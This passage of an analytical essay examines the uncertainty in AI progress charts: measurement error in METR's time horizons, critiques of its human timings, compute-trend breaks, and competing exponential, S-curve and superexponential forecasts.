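error in years = error in OOMs / (OOMs per year).

At 0.5 OOMs a year, a factor of two is worth about seven months.

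### Errors measured in months

The top of Aschenbrenner's range for GPT-4's training compute is five times the bottom, a difference of 0.7 OOMs, or 1.4 years of growth at his rate. Time horizons can be even less certain. Thomas Kwa's January 2026 METR note on the limits of its time-horizon method gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of about 3.5 doublings.

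| Uncertainty | Factor | OOMs | Share of a ten-OOM chart's height | Equivalent in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error of a factor of two | 2 | 0.30 | 3% | 7 months at 0.5 OOMs a year |
| Range for GPT-4's training compute | 5 | 0.70 | 7% | 17 months at 0.5 OOMs a year |
| Interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon | 11 | 1.05 | 11% | 15 months if horizons double every 131 days, 24 months if every 207 |

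Kwa writes that METR intends those error bars to be taken seriously, and that he has no idea whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. He sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

An error in the slope matters more because it grows with the length of the forecast. In four years, a quantity grows 40-fold at 0.4 OOMs a year and 250-fold at 0.6, about six times as much. Growing 100-fold takes five years at the slower rate and three years and four months at the faster one.

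Individual points can have large errors even when a straight line fits them closely. Suppose that true horizons rise evenly over 3.5 OOMs, roughly the distance from GPT-2 to o3, and that 95% of measurements fall within a factor of two of the truth. A straight line would still account for about 98% of the variation in the logarithms, because the errors are small compared with the total rise. With the same errors over a single OOM, it would account for about 78%. The data can therefore be good enough to establish a long trend but too noisy to show whether its pace changed in the last year or two.

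### How long the tasks take people

Nathan Witkin (2026), writing in Transformer, objects most strongly to METR's human completion times. He counts 286 successful timings for the 97 tasks in the main collection, about three per task. METR recruited the engineers it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks, so they aren't a random sample of the profession.

METR also paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on it. For the fastest person, the bonus was the full rate times that average. Witkin argues that most engineers would have earned more by working slowly.

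The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose three engineers each earn $80 an hour on a task that takes two hours on average. An engineer who takes an extra hour earns another $80 and loses the $160 speed bonus only if he would otherwise have been the fastest. The chance of that is one in three, so the expected loss is about $53. But the calculation assumes the engineer had no other work to do. If he could spend that hour on another METR task, he would earn the same $80 and have a chance at more bonuses. The engineers attempted about four tasks each, so working slowly may not have earned them more.

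Witkin's better evidence that the times are too long is that the maintainers of METR's own software repaired it 5 to 18 times faster than the hired engineers did.

According to a March 2026 research note by METR, about 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging three timings reduces the error, and under the note's assumptions the average is within a factor of 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. But Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

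METR's published intervals leave all this out. METR calculates them by *bootstrapping*. It repeatedly draws a new random selection of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and recalculates the horizon each time, but it keeps the human times fixed.

Witkin goes further and says that nobody could calculate proper intervals for the human times, because the sample is biased and the same people were timed on several tasks. Statisticians have standard methods for repeated measurements of one person, but no calculation can recover the average time for all software engineers from a sample of METR's contacts.

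### Public solutions

Witkin also complains that some models may have been trained on the answers. METR drew its main set of tasks from a larger collection, and about a third of the tasks in that collection have public solutions, which probably ended up in models' training data.

METR's research note lists fewer public tasks in the newer set of 228: 28 of the 157 in the main collection, one single-step task and all five machine-learning research problems. When METR left out these tasks, most models' horizons rose or fell by only 5% to 10%, which is fairly good evidence against widespread inflation from memorised answers.

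Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Without the public tasks, its horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three of them, where Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0%, 25% and 50% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in simple checks. The improvement is probably real, because the new model also does well on other optimisation problems, but the horizon estimate still depends heavily on a handful of tasks.

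### Fourteen tasks

Other critics have objected that METR's original set had too few tasks at the lengths that matter most. The horizons of leading models rose from about one hour to about four during 2025, and the set had only 14 tasks in that range.

The critics' example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a measured horizon of 59 minutes. It succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take a person one to two hours, but on none of those that take two to four. Only about six tasks were in the longer range, and most came from cybersecurity contests. The critics suspect that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models in cybersecurity. If so, the low score may partly reflect company policy. METR also publishes descriptions of its tasks, so a company could raise its models' scores by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally.

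The range from one hour to four hours covers two doublings, so the 14 tasks in it average seven per doubling. By a rough calculation, each extra task a model solves lengthens its horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%, which is a month of progress at one doubling every 207 days. Luck on two or three tasks could easily put one company's model ahead of another's, but it could not produce a rise of 3.5 OOMs over six years.

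Running each model more often on the same tasks would help surprisingly little. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if a model's attempts at the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. Attempts after the first therefore give METR little new information.

The short tasks extend the trend back to GPT-2 and might dominate its slope. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* tested this by leaving out the single-step tasks. Without them, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the full 2019 to 2025 rate.

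### Noise at the top of the range

Measurement gets worse as models approach METR's longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably. She regards this as strong evidence of progress, although she doesn't trust the exact time horizon.

With so few long tasks, the shape of the fitted curve strongly affects the result. In one test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it drops to 50% success at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the horizon even though the performance was strictly better. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

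Errors in the human times also tend to inflate the horizons at this end. When task lengths are noisy, the tasks that appear longest are likely to be overestimates, just as the highest scorers on an exam are likely to have been lucky as well as good. METR estimated the effect by adding extra noise, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. Correcting for it might reduce the leading horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% reduction is about half a doubling, or a little over two months at the 131-day rate. Horizons before Opus 4.5 hardly changed, so this error makes the latest part of the line too steep.

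### Whether a constant error matters

Witkin says he has repeatedly heard the reply that the human times are faulty, but that the faults affect all the tasks equally. If every task really takes a fifth as long as METR thinks, the whole line moves down by 0.7 OOMs but keeps its slope. Forecast dates then move by a fixed amount, and the doubling time doesn't change.

Witkin answers that the error need not be constant. Expertise makes little difference on a two-second task, but a specialist might finish a long one in a fraction of the time. Correcting the times would then shorten long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, and horizons would be growing more slowly than the chart shows.

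The calculation below uses METR's original trend to work out the size of this effect. It starts with o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and finds when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month. It uses the lowest and highest of METR's figures for the maintainers' advantage. The "growing" rows apply the full correction to o3's horizon and none to GPT-2's two-second horizon.

| Correction to the human times | o3's horizon | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
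|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 minutes | 207 days | End of 2028 |
| All tasks 5 times shorter | 22 minutes | 207 days | Spring 2030 |
| Growing to 5 times shorter | 22 minutes | 258 days | Mid-2031 |
| All tasks 18 times shorter | 6 minutes | 207 days | Spring 2031 |
| Growing to 18 times shorter | 6 minutes | 322 days | Autumn 2034 |

Horizons have since grown faster than this trend, so the dates are useful only for comparison with each other. They support Witkin's point that an uneven error is worse than a constant one. In the most extreme case, an uneven error delays the forecast by almost six years. But even in that case horizons would be growing exponentially and doubling in less than a year, so the dates don't support his conclusion that nobody can learn anything meaningful from METR's data.

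Some uneven errors flatten the line instead. METR watched recordings of 50 timing sessions and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin cites this as proof that the times are inflated. But this overhead inflates the times for short tasks proportionally more than those for long ones, so removing it would lower the early models' horizons most and make the line steeper.

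Kwa argues in the January note that even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the doubling time, because the longest tasks on the chart take roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. He also reports that adding random noise to the human times barely changed the results.

That defence is weaker for recent years, which cover a narrower range. Suppose METR's times are right for tasks of a few minutes but three times too long for tasks of half a day. Calculated from the first and last models alone, the doubling time since 2019 would lengthen by about 12%, and the doubling time since GPT-4 by about 27%, from 131 days to 166. Kwa acknowledges the problem and credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR has consistently misjudged how long those tasks take, it may also have misjudged how much progress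 sped up in 2025.

### The November 2026 reanalysis

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, is the most direct test of this dispute. METR treats each task's human time as a known number, but the reanalysis accounts for uncertainty from the small number of timings, the tasks where researchers had to guess, and the attempts that failed. It carries that uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times.

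The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and the intervals around individual horizons widened by 14%. Witkin was right that METR's intervals omit the uncertainty in human completion times, but random timing errors matter much less than he expected because they largely cancel out across many tasks.

The horizons themselves are much less certain. A consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at one doubling every 131 days.

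Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An engineer who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would have taken them longer than that, but METR's averages exclude this information. Kwa explains that METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If excluding failures is a mistake, it makes METR's horizons too short, whereas Witkin's objections mostly imply that they are too long.

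ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling time. If stronger engineers tended to attempt the harder tasks, the measured times for long tasks would be shorter than a typical engineer would need. Correcting for that would make the trend steeper, the opposite of what Witkin predicts. METR could settle the question by releasing data on who attempted which tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked for that data.

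The reanalysis keeps METR's choice of tasks, so it can't address Witkin's objection that the tasks are too tidy to represent real work. In a reply to readers in Transformer, he adds that other benchmarks with similar trends don't provide independent support, because many of them also rely on guesses about how long tasks take humans, and because AI companies train their models for all of them.

### Plotting only the record-setters

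METR fits its trend to the leading models and leaves out the many weaker ones. This makes sense for forecasting when AI will first be able to do something. But it makes progress look smoother than it is, because a series of record highs can never go down, even if half of all new models are worse than the ones they replace.

Choosing the highest of several noisy measurements also favours lucky ones. Suppose that several models all have a true horizon of exactly 60 minutes, and that each measurement has an independent error, within a factor of two 95% of the time:

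| Models tested | Typical record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes |
| 3 | 81 minutes |
| 10 | 103 minutes |
| 30 | 124 minutes |

The record doubles even though no model is better than the first. But the effect soon weakens, because each further increase requires about three times as many models, so it can't explain a trend in which horizons keep doubling. The real effect is probably smaller than in the table, because all the models attempt the same tasks and their errors tend to be correlated.

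If the number of competing models and the size of the errors stayed the same every year, luck would raise every record by about the same proportion and wouldn't change the slope. But METR's error bars have widened. If three equally good models are measured with errors of up to a factor of four instead of two, the typical record rises from 81 minutes to 109. With a doubling time of 131 days, the noisier measurement alone would add nearly two months of apparent progress.

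## Breaks in the trend and curves that fit equally well

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* charted the largest AI training runs since 2012 on a logarithmic scale. It reported that training compute grew by a factor of more than 300,000 between the image-recognition network AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Compute doubled every 3.4 months, which is about 1.06 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Moore's law would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period. OpenAI wrote that, as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of the day.

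The trend ended around the time OpenAI published it, according to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. The compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Growth then resumed at a slower rate. Researchers who made their own count in 2022 found that compute had doubled every 5.7 months since 2012, and Epoch AI's current figure for frontier language models since 2020 is every 5.2 months.

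### What the old trend would have cost

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated the cost of staying on OpenAI's trend line. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it cost about $450 at Google's cloud prices. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, or at least $1.65 million. To stay on the line, a model would have needed over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021.

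| Date | Cost of the largest training run, if the trend had held | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | Over $20 trillion | The whole output of the United States |

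Cheaper chips would barely have delayed the last date. It would have come five months later if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and eleven months later if it doubled every two, because the compute required would double seven times in those two years. Lohn and Musser also estimated that by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If they had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, that date would have come only a year later.

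They correctly concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest. They also expected future progress to come far more from efficiency than from massive increases in compute, which was only partly right. Grok 4, from July 2025, used more than 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. Continuing the old trend would have required about 1,000 times more than Grok 4 used. Compute kept growing exponentially but at a slower rate, so it would have been equally wrong to treat the break as the end of scaling or to ignore it.

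### How the starting point sets the slope

Lohn and Musser thought the 3.4-month trend had more or less held until GPT-3 in 2020, whereas the other critique dates its end to 2018. The disagreement comes from one unusual model, AlphaGo Zero, which had already used more than half as much compute as GPT-3. Extended back to the start of 2018, Lohn and Musser's line gives about 55 petaFLOPS-days, and AlphaGo Zero is over 30 times above that. Growth almost stops if we measure from AlphaGo Zero, but GPT-3 is only 0.7 OOMs below the line, which can reasonably be put down to scatter.

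| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2012, roughly Moore's law | 2 years | 1.4× | 0.15 |
| 2012 to 2018, OpenAI | 3.4 months | 12× | 1.06 |
| 2018 to 2021, largest run only | Over 3 years | Under 1.3× | Under 0.1 |
| 2012 to 2022, later count | 5.7 months | 4.3× | 0.63 |
| Since 2020, Epoch AI | 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 |

Forecasters who extend METR's time horizons also have to choose a doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours in November 2025. Extending that by a year gives 16 hours at METR's original doubling time of 207 days, 33 hours at 131 days and 83 hours at 89 days. Cotra hedged between the slopes when she forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, since the long-run rate alone gave a little under 20.

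### An exponential or the start of an S-curve

A break can also be a gradual bend towards a ceiling. Let *E* be an exponential, *L* the logistic curve that follows it at first, and *K* the ceiling at which the logistic curve levels off. Then

*E* / *L* = 1 / (1 − *L*/*K*),

so the gap between the two depends only on how much of the ceiling the logistic curve has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the exponential is 11% higher, a gap of 0.05 OOMs, or half a millimetre on a chart that gives each OOM a centimetre. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high (0.3 OOMs), and at 90% it is ten times as high (1 OOM).

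The formula also shows that we can learn little about a series' ceiling from the fact that it is still on trend. Suppose the longest time horizon is 16 hours and lies within a factor of two of the exponential. The ceiling could then be as low as 32 hours. Even if the data ruled out a gap larger than 11%, the ceiling could still be 160 hours, just short of the working month that Kwa and colleagues used as their target.

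The bend would also become visible late. While the quantity rises from 10% to 50% of its ceiling, the matching exponential grows ninefold, which takes about 3.2 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the quantity would go from 10% of its ceiling, where the bend is still too small to see, to 50% in less than a year.

The physicist who writes as titotal gives a practical example in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The AI Futures Project had fitted a logistic curve to models' scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, the score it assigned to the best human. The forecasters assumed that the curve would level off at 2.0. When titotal let a computer choose the ceiling instead, the fit implied that models had nearly reached their maximum. The forecasters reported that ceilings from 1.75 to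 2.25 gave similar dates, but all of those are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 models would never reach that score.

### A predicted plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. METR had considered an S-curve and put its *inflection point*, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025.

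Ge and colleagues' result depends heavily on how they measured errors. They fitted their S-curve to the horizons in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so that an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. The S-curve's typical error is about 5 minutes, against about 18 for METR's exponential. But 5 minutes is 4% of GPT-5's horizon and 150 times GPT-2's, which was two seconds. A fit in minutes therefore mainly describes the last two years of data, when the longest horizons were long enough to affect it.

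Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here *base* is the ability a model gets from its size and data, and *reasoning* is the gain from training it to think step by step before it answers, which is zero for models without that training. The two γ's are fitted constants. Each component follows its own S-curve over time, like Kurzweil's successive computing paradigms. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives.

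They also proved a theorem about a simplified version, the product of several evenly spaced S-curves. With four curves, the product at first grows four times as fast as a single curve, measured in OOMs. As each curve levels off, the growth rate drops to roughly three times that of a single curve, then two, one and finally zero. On a logarithmic chart the product bends downward long before it flattens, but METR's line has become steeper since 2024. The fitted model can produce an upward bend because its reasoning term starts only with OpenAI's o1, in September 2024.

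Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses in their analysis. They tested their models on the same data they used to fit them, their two-component model has more parameters than METR's line, and they had little evidence that the components multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are.

The simple S-curve failed almost at once. It put the inflection point in mid-2025, when the best horizon was a little under two hours. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the implied ceiling was about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its wide interval, 5.3 hours, was above that ceiling.

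The two-component forecast lasted longer, but so far it looks wrong too. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. METR's original line, extended from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, gives only 11 hours for that date, so the plain exponential was also too low. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, and a slowdown that began in the summer might not yet show in a fitted doubling time. The possibility of a ceiling not yet visible in the data justifies wider error bars, but dating the plateau, as Ge and colleagues did, requires much stronger evidence.

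### The opposite bet

For its scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extended METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in spring 2025. The forecasters put a 45% probability on the horizon growing faster than exponentially, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months and each later one taking 10% less time than the one before.

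The total time for all future doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in early 2029:

| Months since the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 21 | 16 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 32 | 6 working months | 36 hours |
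| 41 | 2,100 working years | 147 hours |
| 45 | Infinite | 256 hours |

Critics objected to the last row. As titotal pointed out, the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on where it starts, so a model that began at a nanosecond would reach any threshold by that same date. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2025) answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also assume a longer first doubling time. It argues that the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, and that a system with a nanosecond horizon would be much further back on the curve.

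That answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends on two numbers. The curve reaches infinity in late 2032 if each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, and in late 2027 if each takes 15% less. The original model set this reduction at 10% in every simulation of the curve. A later version included uncertainty about it.

The past data can't show which curve is right. Two three-parameter curves that titotal fitted to METR's 11 points are almost indistinguishable over the years with data, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Another of titotal's charts has six curves, each with a plausible reason for giving some points more weight than others. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit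 on their own blog.

They defend the shape of their curve with two arguments that don't depend on the fit. First, METR points out that a system better than people at every task would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. Second, long tasks draw repeatedly on the same few skills, such as planning, breaking a job into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may take a lot of new specialised knowledge.

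In titotal's opinion, the second argument could support the opposite conclusion for language models, because the internet has far more worked examples of short tasks than of year-long ones. The first argument is stronger but gives little indication of timing. A curve can be exponential for years and grow faster than that only near the end. Lifland himself expects the effect to become substantial between horizons of weeks and months, whereas the forecast needed it to begin at 15 minutes.

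Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder under this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo nonetheless decided that they should have put more than 45% probability on the faster-than-exponential curve.

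Early results seemed to count against it. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a commenter replied that the *AI 2027* graph showed four hours by the end of that year. By November 2026 the curve in the table reaches about ten hours, and the steady one about five. At the usual ratio between METR's 50% and 80% horizons, the new 50% figure of 27 hours suggests an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours. That is closer to the steady curve, but the two curves differ only by a factor of two, which is too little to decide between them.

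There is now some direct evidence, from one company, that AI is speeding up AI research, which could bend the trend line upward. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. A single doubling of the slope is also consistent with both a continuing acceleration and a one-time shift to a steeper straight line.

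### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for an earlier change of slope in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well they predicted the following six months, then added another point and repeated. This is a better test than closeness of fit, because an overly flexible curve usually predicts badly.

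Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the trend best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. It also warned that the three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

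Gregory Lewis, who treats benchmark scores as little more than rankings in his essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, suggests that the bend may instead come from the switch from one set of tests to another. All three measures that accelerated combine several tests, while WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best, is just one benchmark.

This is suggestive, but WeirdML also differs in allowing models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest bend in the trend.

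On METR's chart, single-step tasks give way to longer ones between 30 seconds and a minute. GPT-4 was already past that point in 2023, too early to explain a bend in 2024. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes is a better candidate. Leading models crossed it between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 minutes in early 2025, so their horizons rose with unusually little improvement in ability. If that were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed again after the models crossed it, but horizons rose from one hour to more than 16 in little over a year.

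The acceleration therefore looks real for tasks with checkable answers, at least since 2025. How long it lasts depends on the cause. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, written after METR's January 2026 update, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

The gain could be temporary. If a hypothetical company's total training compute grows fivefold a year, and it raises the share for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% in a single year, its compute for reinforcement learning grows 250-fold that year. The next year it can grow at most tenfold, even if the company uses all its training compute for reinforcement learning, and after that only as fast as the total. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, so the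 predicted slowdown had not appeared by then.

### The price of the next order of magnitude

At fixed prices, each OOM of training compute costs ten times as much as the last. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, or 0.17 OOMs a year. At that rate, a company with a constant budget would have to wait almost six years for one more OOM. Training compute has been growing by 0.7 OOMs a year, so about three-quarters of the growth has come from spending more.

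Chip production is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, the share of new chips it needs doubles every year. If it needs 5% of them now, it would need all of them in a little over four years. If it needs 1% now, reaching that point would take just over two years longer.

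The leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, so for now they could expand by buying a larger share. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building computing capacity faster would require dramatic economic changes. Ten times that investment would equal about a third of annual US output.

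Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent up to $30 million of chips almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion of them in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant, costing $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three. Each of these steps is between about half an OOM and one and a half OOMs on the chart, but each takes longer than the one before.

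Aschenbrenner accepts that the scale-up can't last. In "It's this decade or bust", an addendum to the first chapter of his series, he argues that much of the recent growth came from gains that can happen only once. Companies went from spending almost nothing on training to spending billions, and a trillion-dollar cluster would be close to the most anyone could afford. Chip designers gained a great deal by specialising in AI and using less precise numbers. Lohn and Musser had noticed this about chips in 2022. Nvidia's newest chip at the time did only 5% more full-precision operations per dollar than its 2017 model, but less precise arithmetic let it train networks two to three times as fast, and there is a limit to how much precision designers can give up.

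Aschenbrenner sees this as a reason to expect AGI either soon or much later. Suppose someone thinks AGI will take between 0 and 10 more OOMs of effective compute, with every amount equally likely. At 1 OOM a year, the chance of reaching it rises by 10 percentage points a year, to 60% after six years. If growth then drops to a quarter of an OOM a year, the remaining 40 points take another 16 years. The slowdown explains why the probability is concentrated in this decade, but the 60% depends on the assumption that 10 OOMs are enough. If the range were 0 to 30, the chance after the same six years would be only 20%.

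## How critics redrew the charts

Ge and colleagues disputed METR's trend by fitting a different curve. Other critics keep the straight line but change the vertical axis, the success rate a model must reach, or the tasks and models on the chart. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that plots METR's results, lets readers make the first two changes by switching between linear and logarithmic axes and between 50% and 80% success.

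### From a logarithmic axis to a linear one

The table shows how high each model sits on a chart 100 millimetres tall. The logarithmic axis starts at two seconds, GPT-2's time horizon. The horizons come from two versions of METR's task set, except GPT-3.5's, which is a rounded figure from the newsletter Understanding AI.

| Model | Time horizon | Logarithmic axis | Linear axis | Linear axis, drawn in August 2025 |
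|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 26 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.4 mm |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 47 mm | 0.4 mm | 3 mm |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 73 mm | 6 mm | 43 mm |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 81 mm | 14 mm | 100 mm |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | 88 mm | 31 mm | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 97 mm | 75 mm | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 100 mm | 100 mm | |

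On the linear axis, the models of 2019 to 2024 lie along the bottom and the last few rise steeply. Some people will find this more alarming than a steady slope, and others will trust it less because the spike consists entirely of the three or four newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. The linear axis makes the size of that uncertainty easier to see. The upper end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, which is 17 millimetres above the model's point on the logarithmic chart and more than 30 centimetres above it on the linear one.

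The point where a linear chart seems to take off also depends on when someone draws it. In August 2025, with GPT-5 at the top, the takeoff seemed to begin with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the 2026 version, the same model is barely above the horizontal axis. Modis made this objection to Kurzweil's "knee", and it applies to any exponential on a linear axis.

METR's data form a spike on a linear axis, though some critics expect a linear chart to look less dramatic than a logarithmic one. A reader commented below one of Gary Marcus's articles that linear progress looks exponential on a logarithmic scale, and that METR's data would show steady, incremental gains on a linear axis. Linear progress actually flattens out on a logarithmic scale.

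A reader who replied to Nathan Witkin's critique in Transformer gave the best reason to keep the logarithmic axis. The reader conceded that the hours on METR's axis are dubious, but argued that people pay attention to the chart because its points form a straight line. If growth is exponential, the reader argued, the exact values hardly matter. A linear axis makes that evidence harder to see, because few people can tell by eye whether a rising curve is exponential.

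### From 50% success to 80% or more

In May 2026, after METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at 50% success, which he called an arbitrary level. METR's tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. He added that reliability has been generative AI's main problem, and that a chart of 50% success doesn't address it.

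METR publishes an 80% version, and Marcus acknowledges that it has the same general shape at a much lower level, as METR's formula implies. The invented model used earlier to explain that formula, with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, gives these results for stricter thresholds:

| Required success rate | Time horizon | Delay behind the 50% line, if horizons double every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 128 minutes | none |
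| 80% | 26 minutes | 10 months |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 21 months |
| 99% | 38 seconds | 33 months |

On these assumptions, the stricter standard shortens the horizon from two hours to 38 seconds but delays any forecast by less than three years. Marcus's point therefore matters a great deal for what companies can safely delegate to a model today, but much less for a forecast that extends to the 2030s.

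Real models don't follow the formula exactly. According to METR's estimates when GPT-5 came out, which tdo posted, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 49% longer than o3's, but its 80% horizon was only 25% longer. A gap that small could easily be noise, but if it persisted over many models, reliability would be improving more slowly than the main chart suggests.

There is also less evidence for the higher thresholds. Measuring 99% success requires counting rare failures, and a single faulty task among a hundred short ones could make the target unreachable. Marcus notes that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. The last two rows of the table come from extrapolating a fitted curve, a step that critics of the chart usually distrust.

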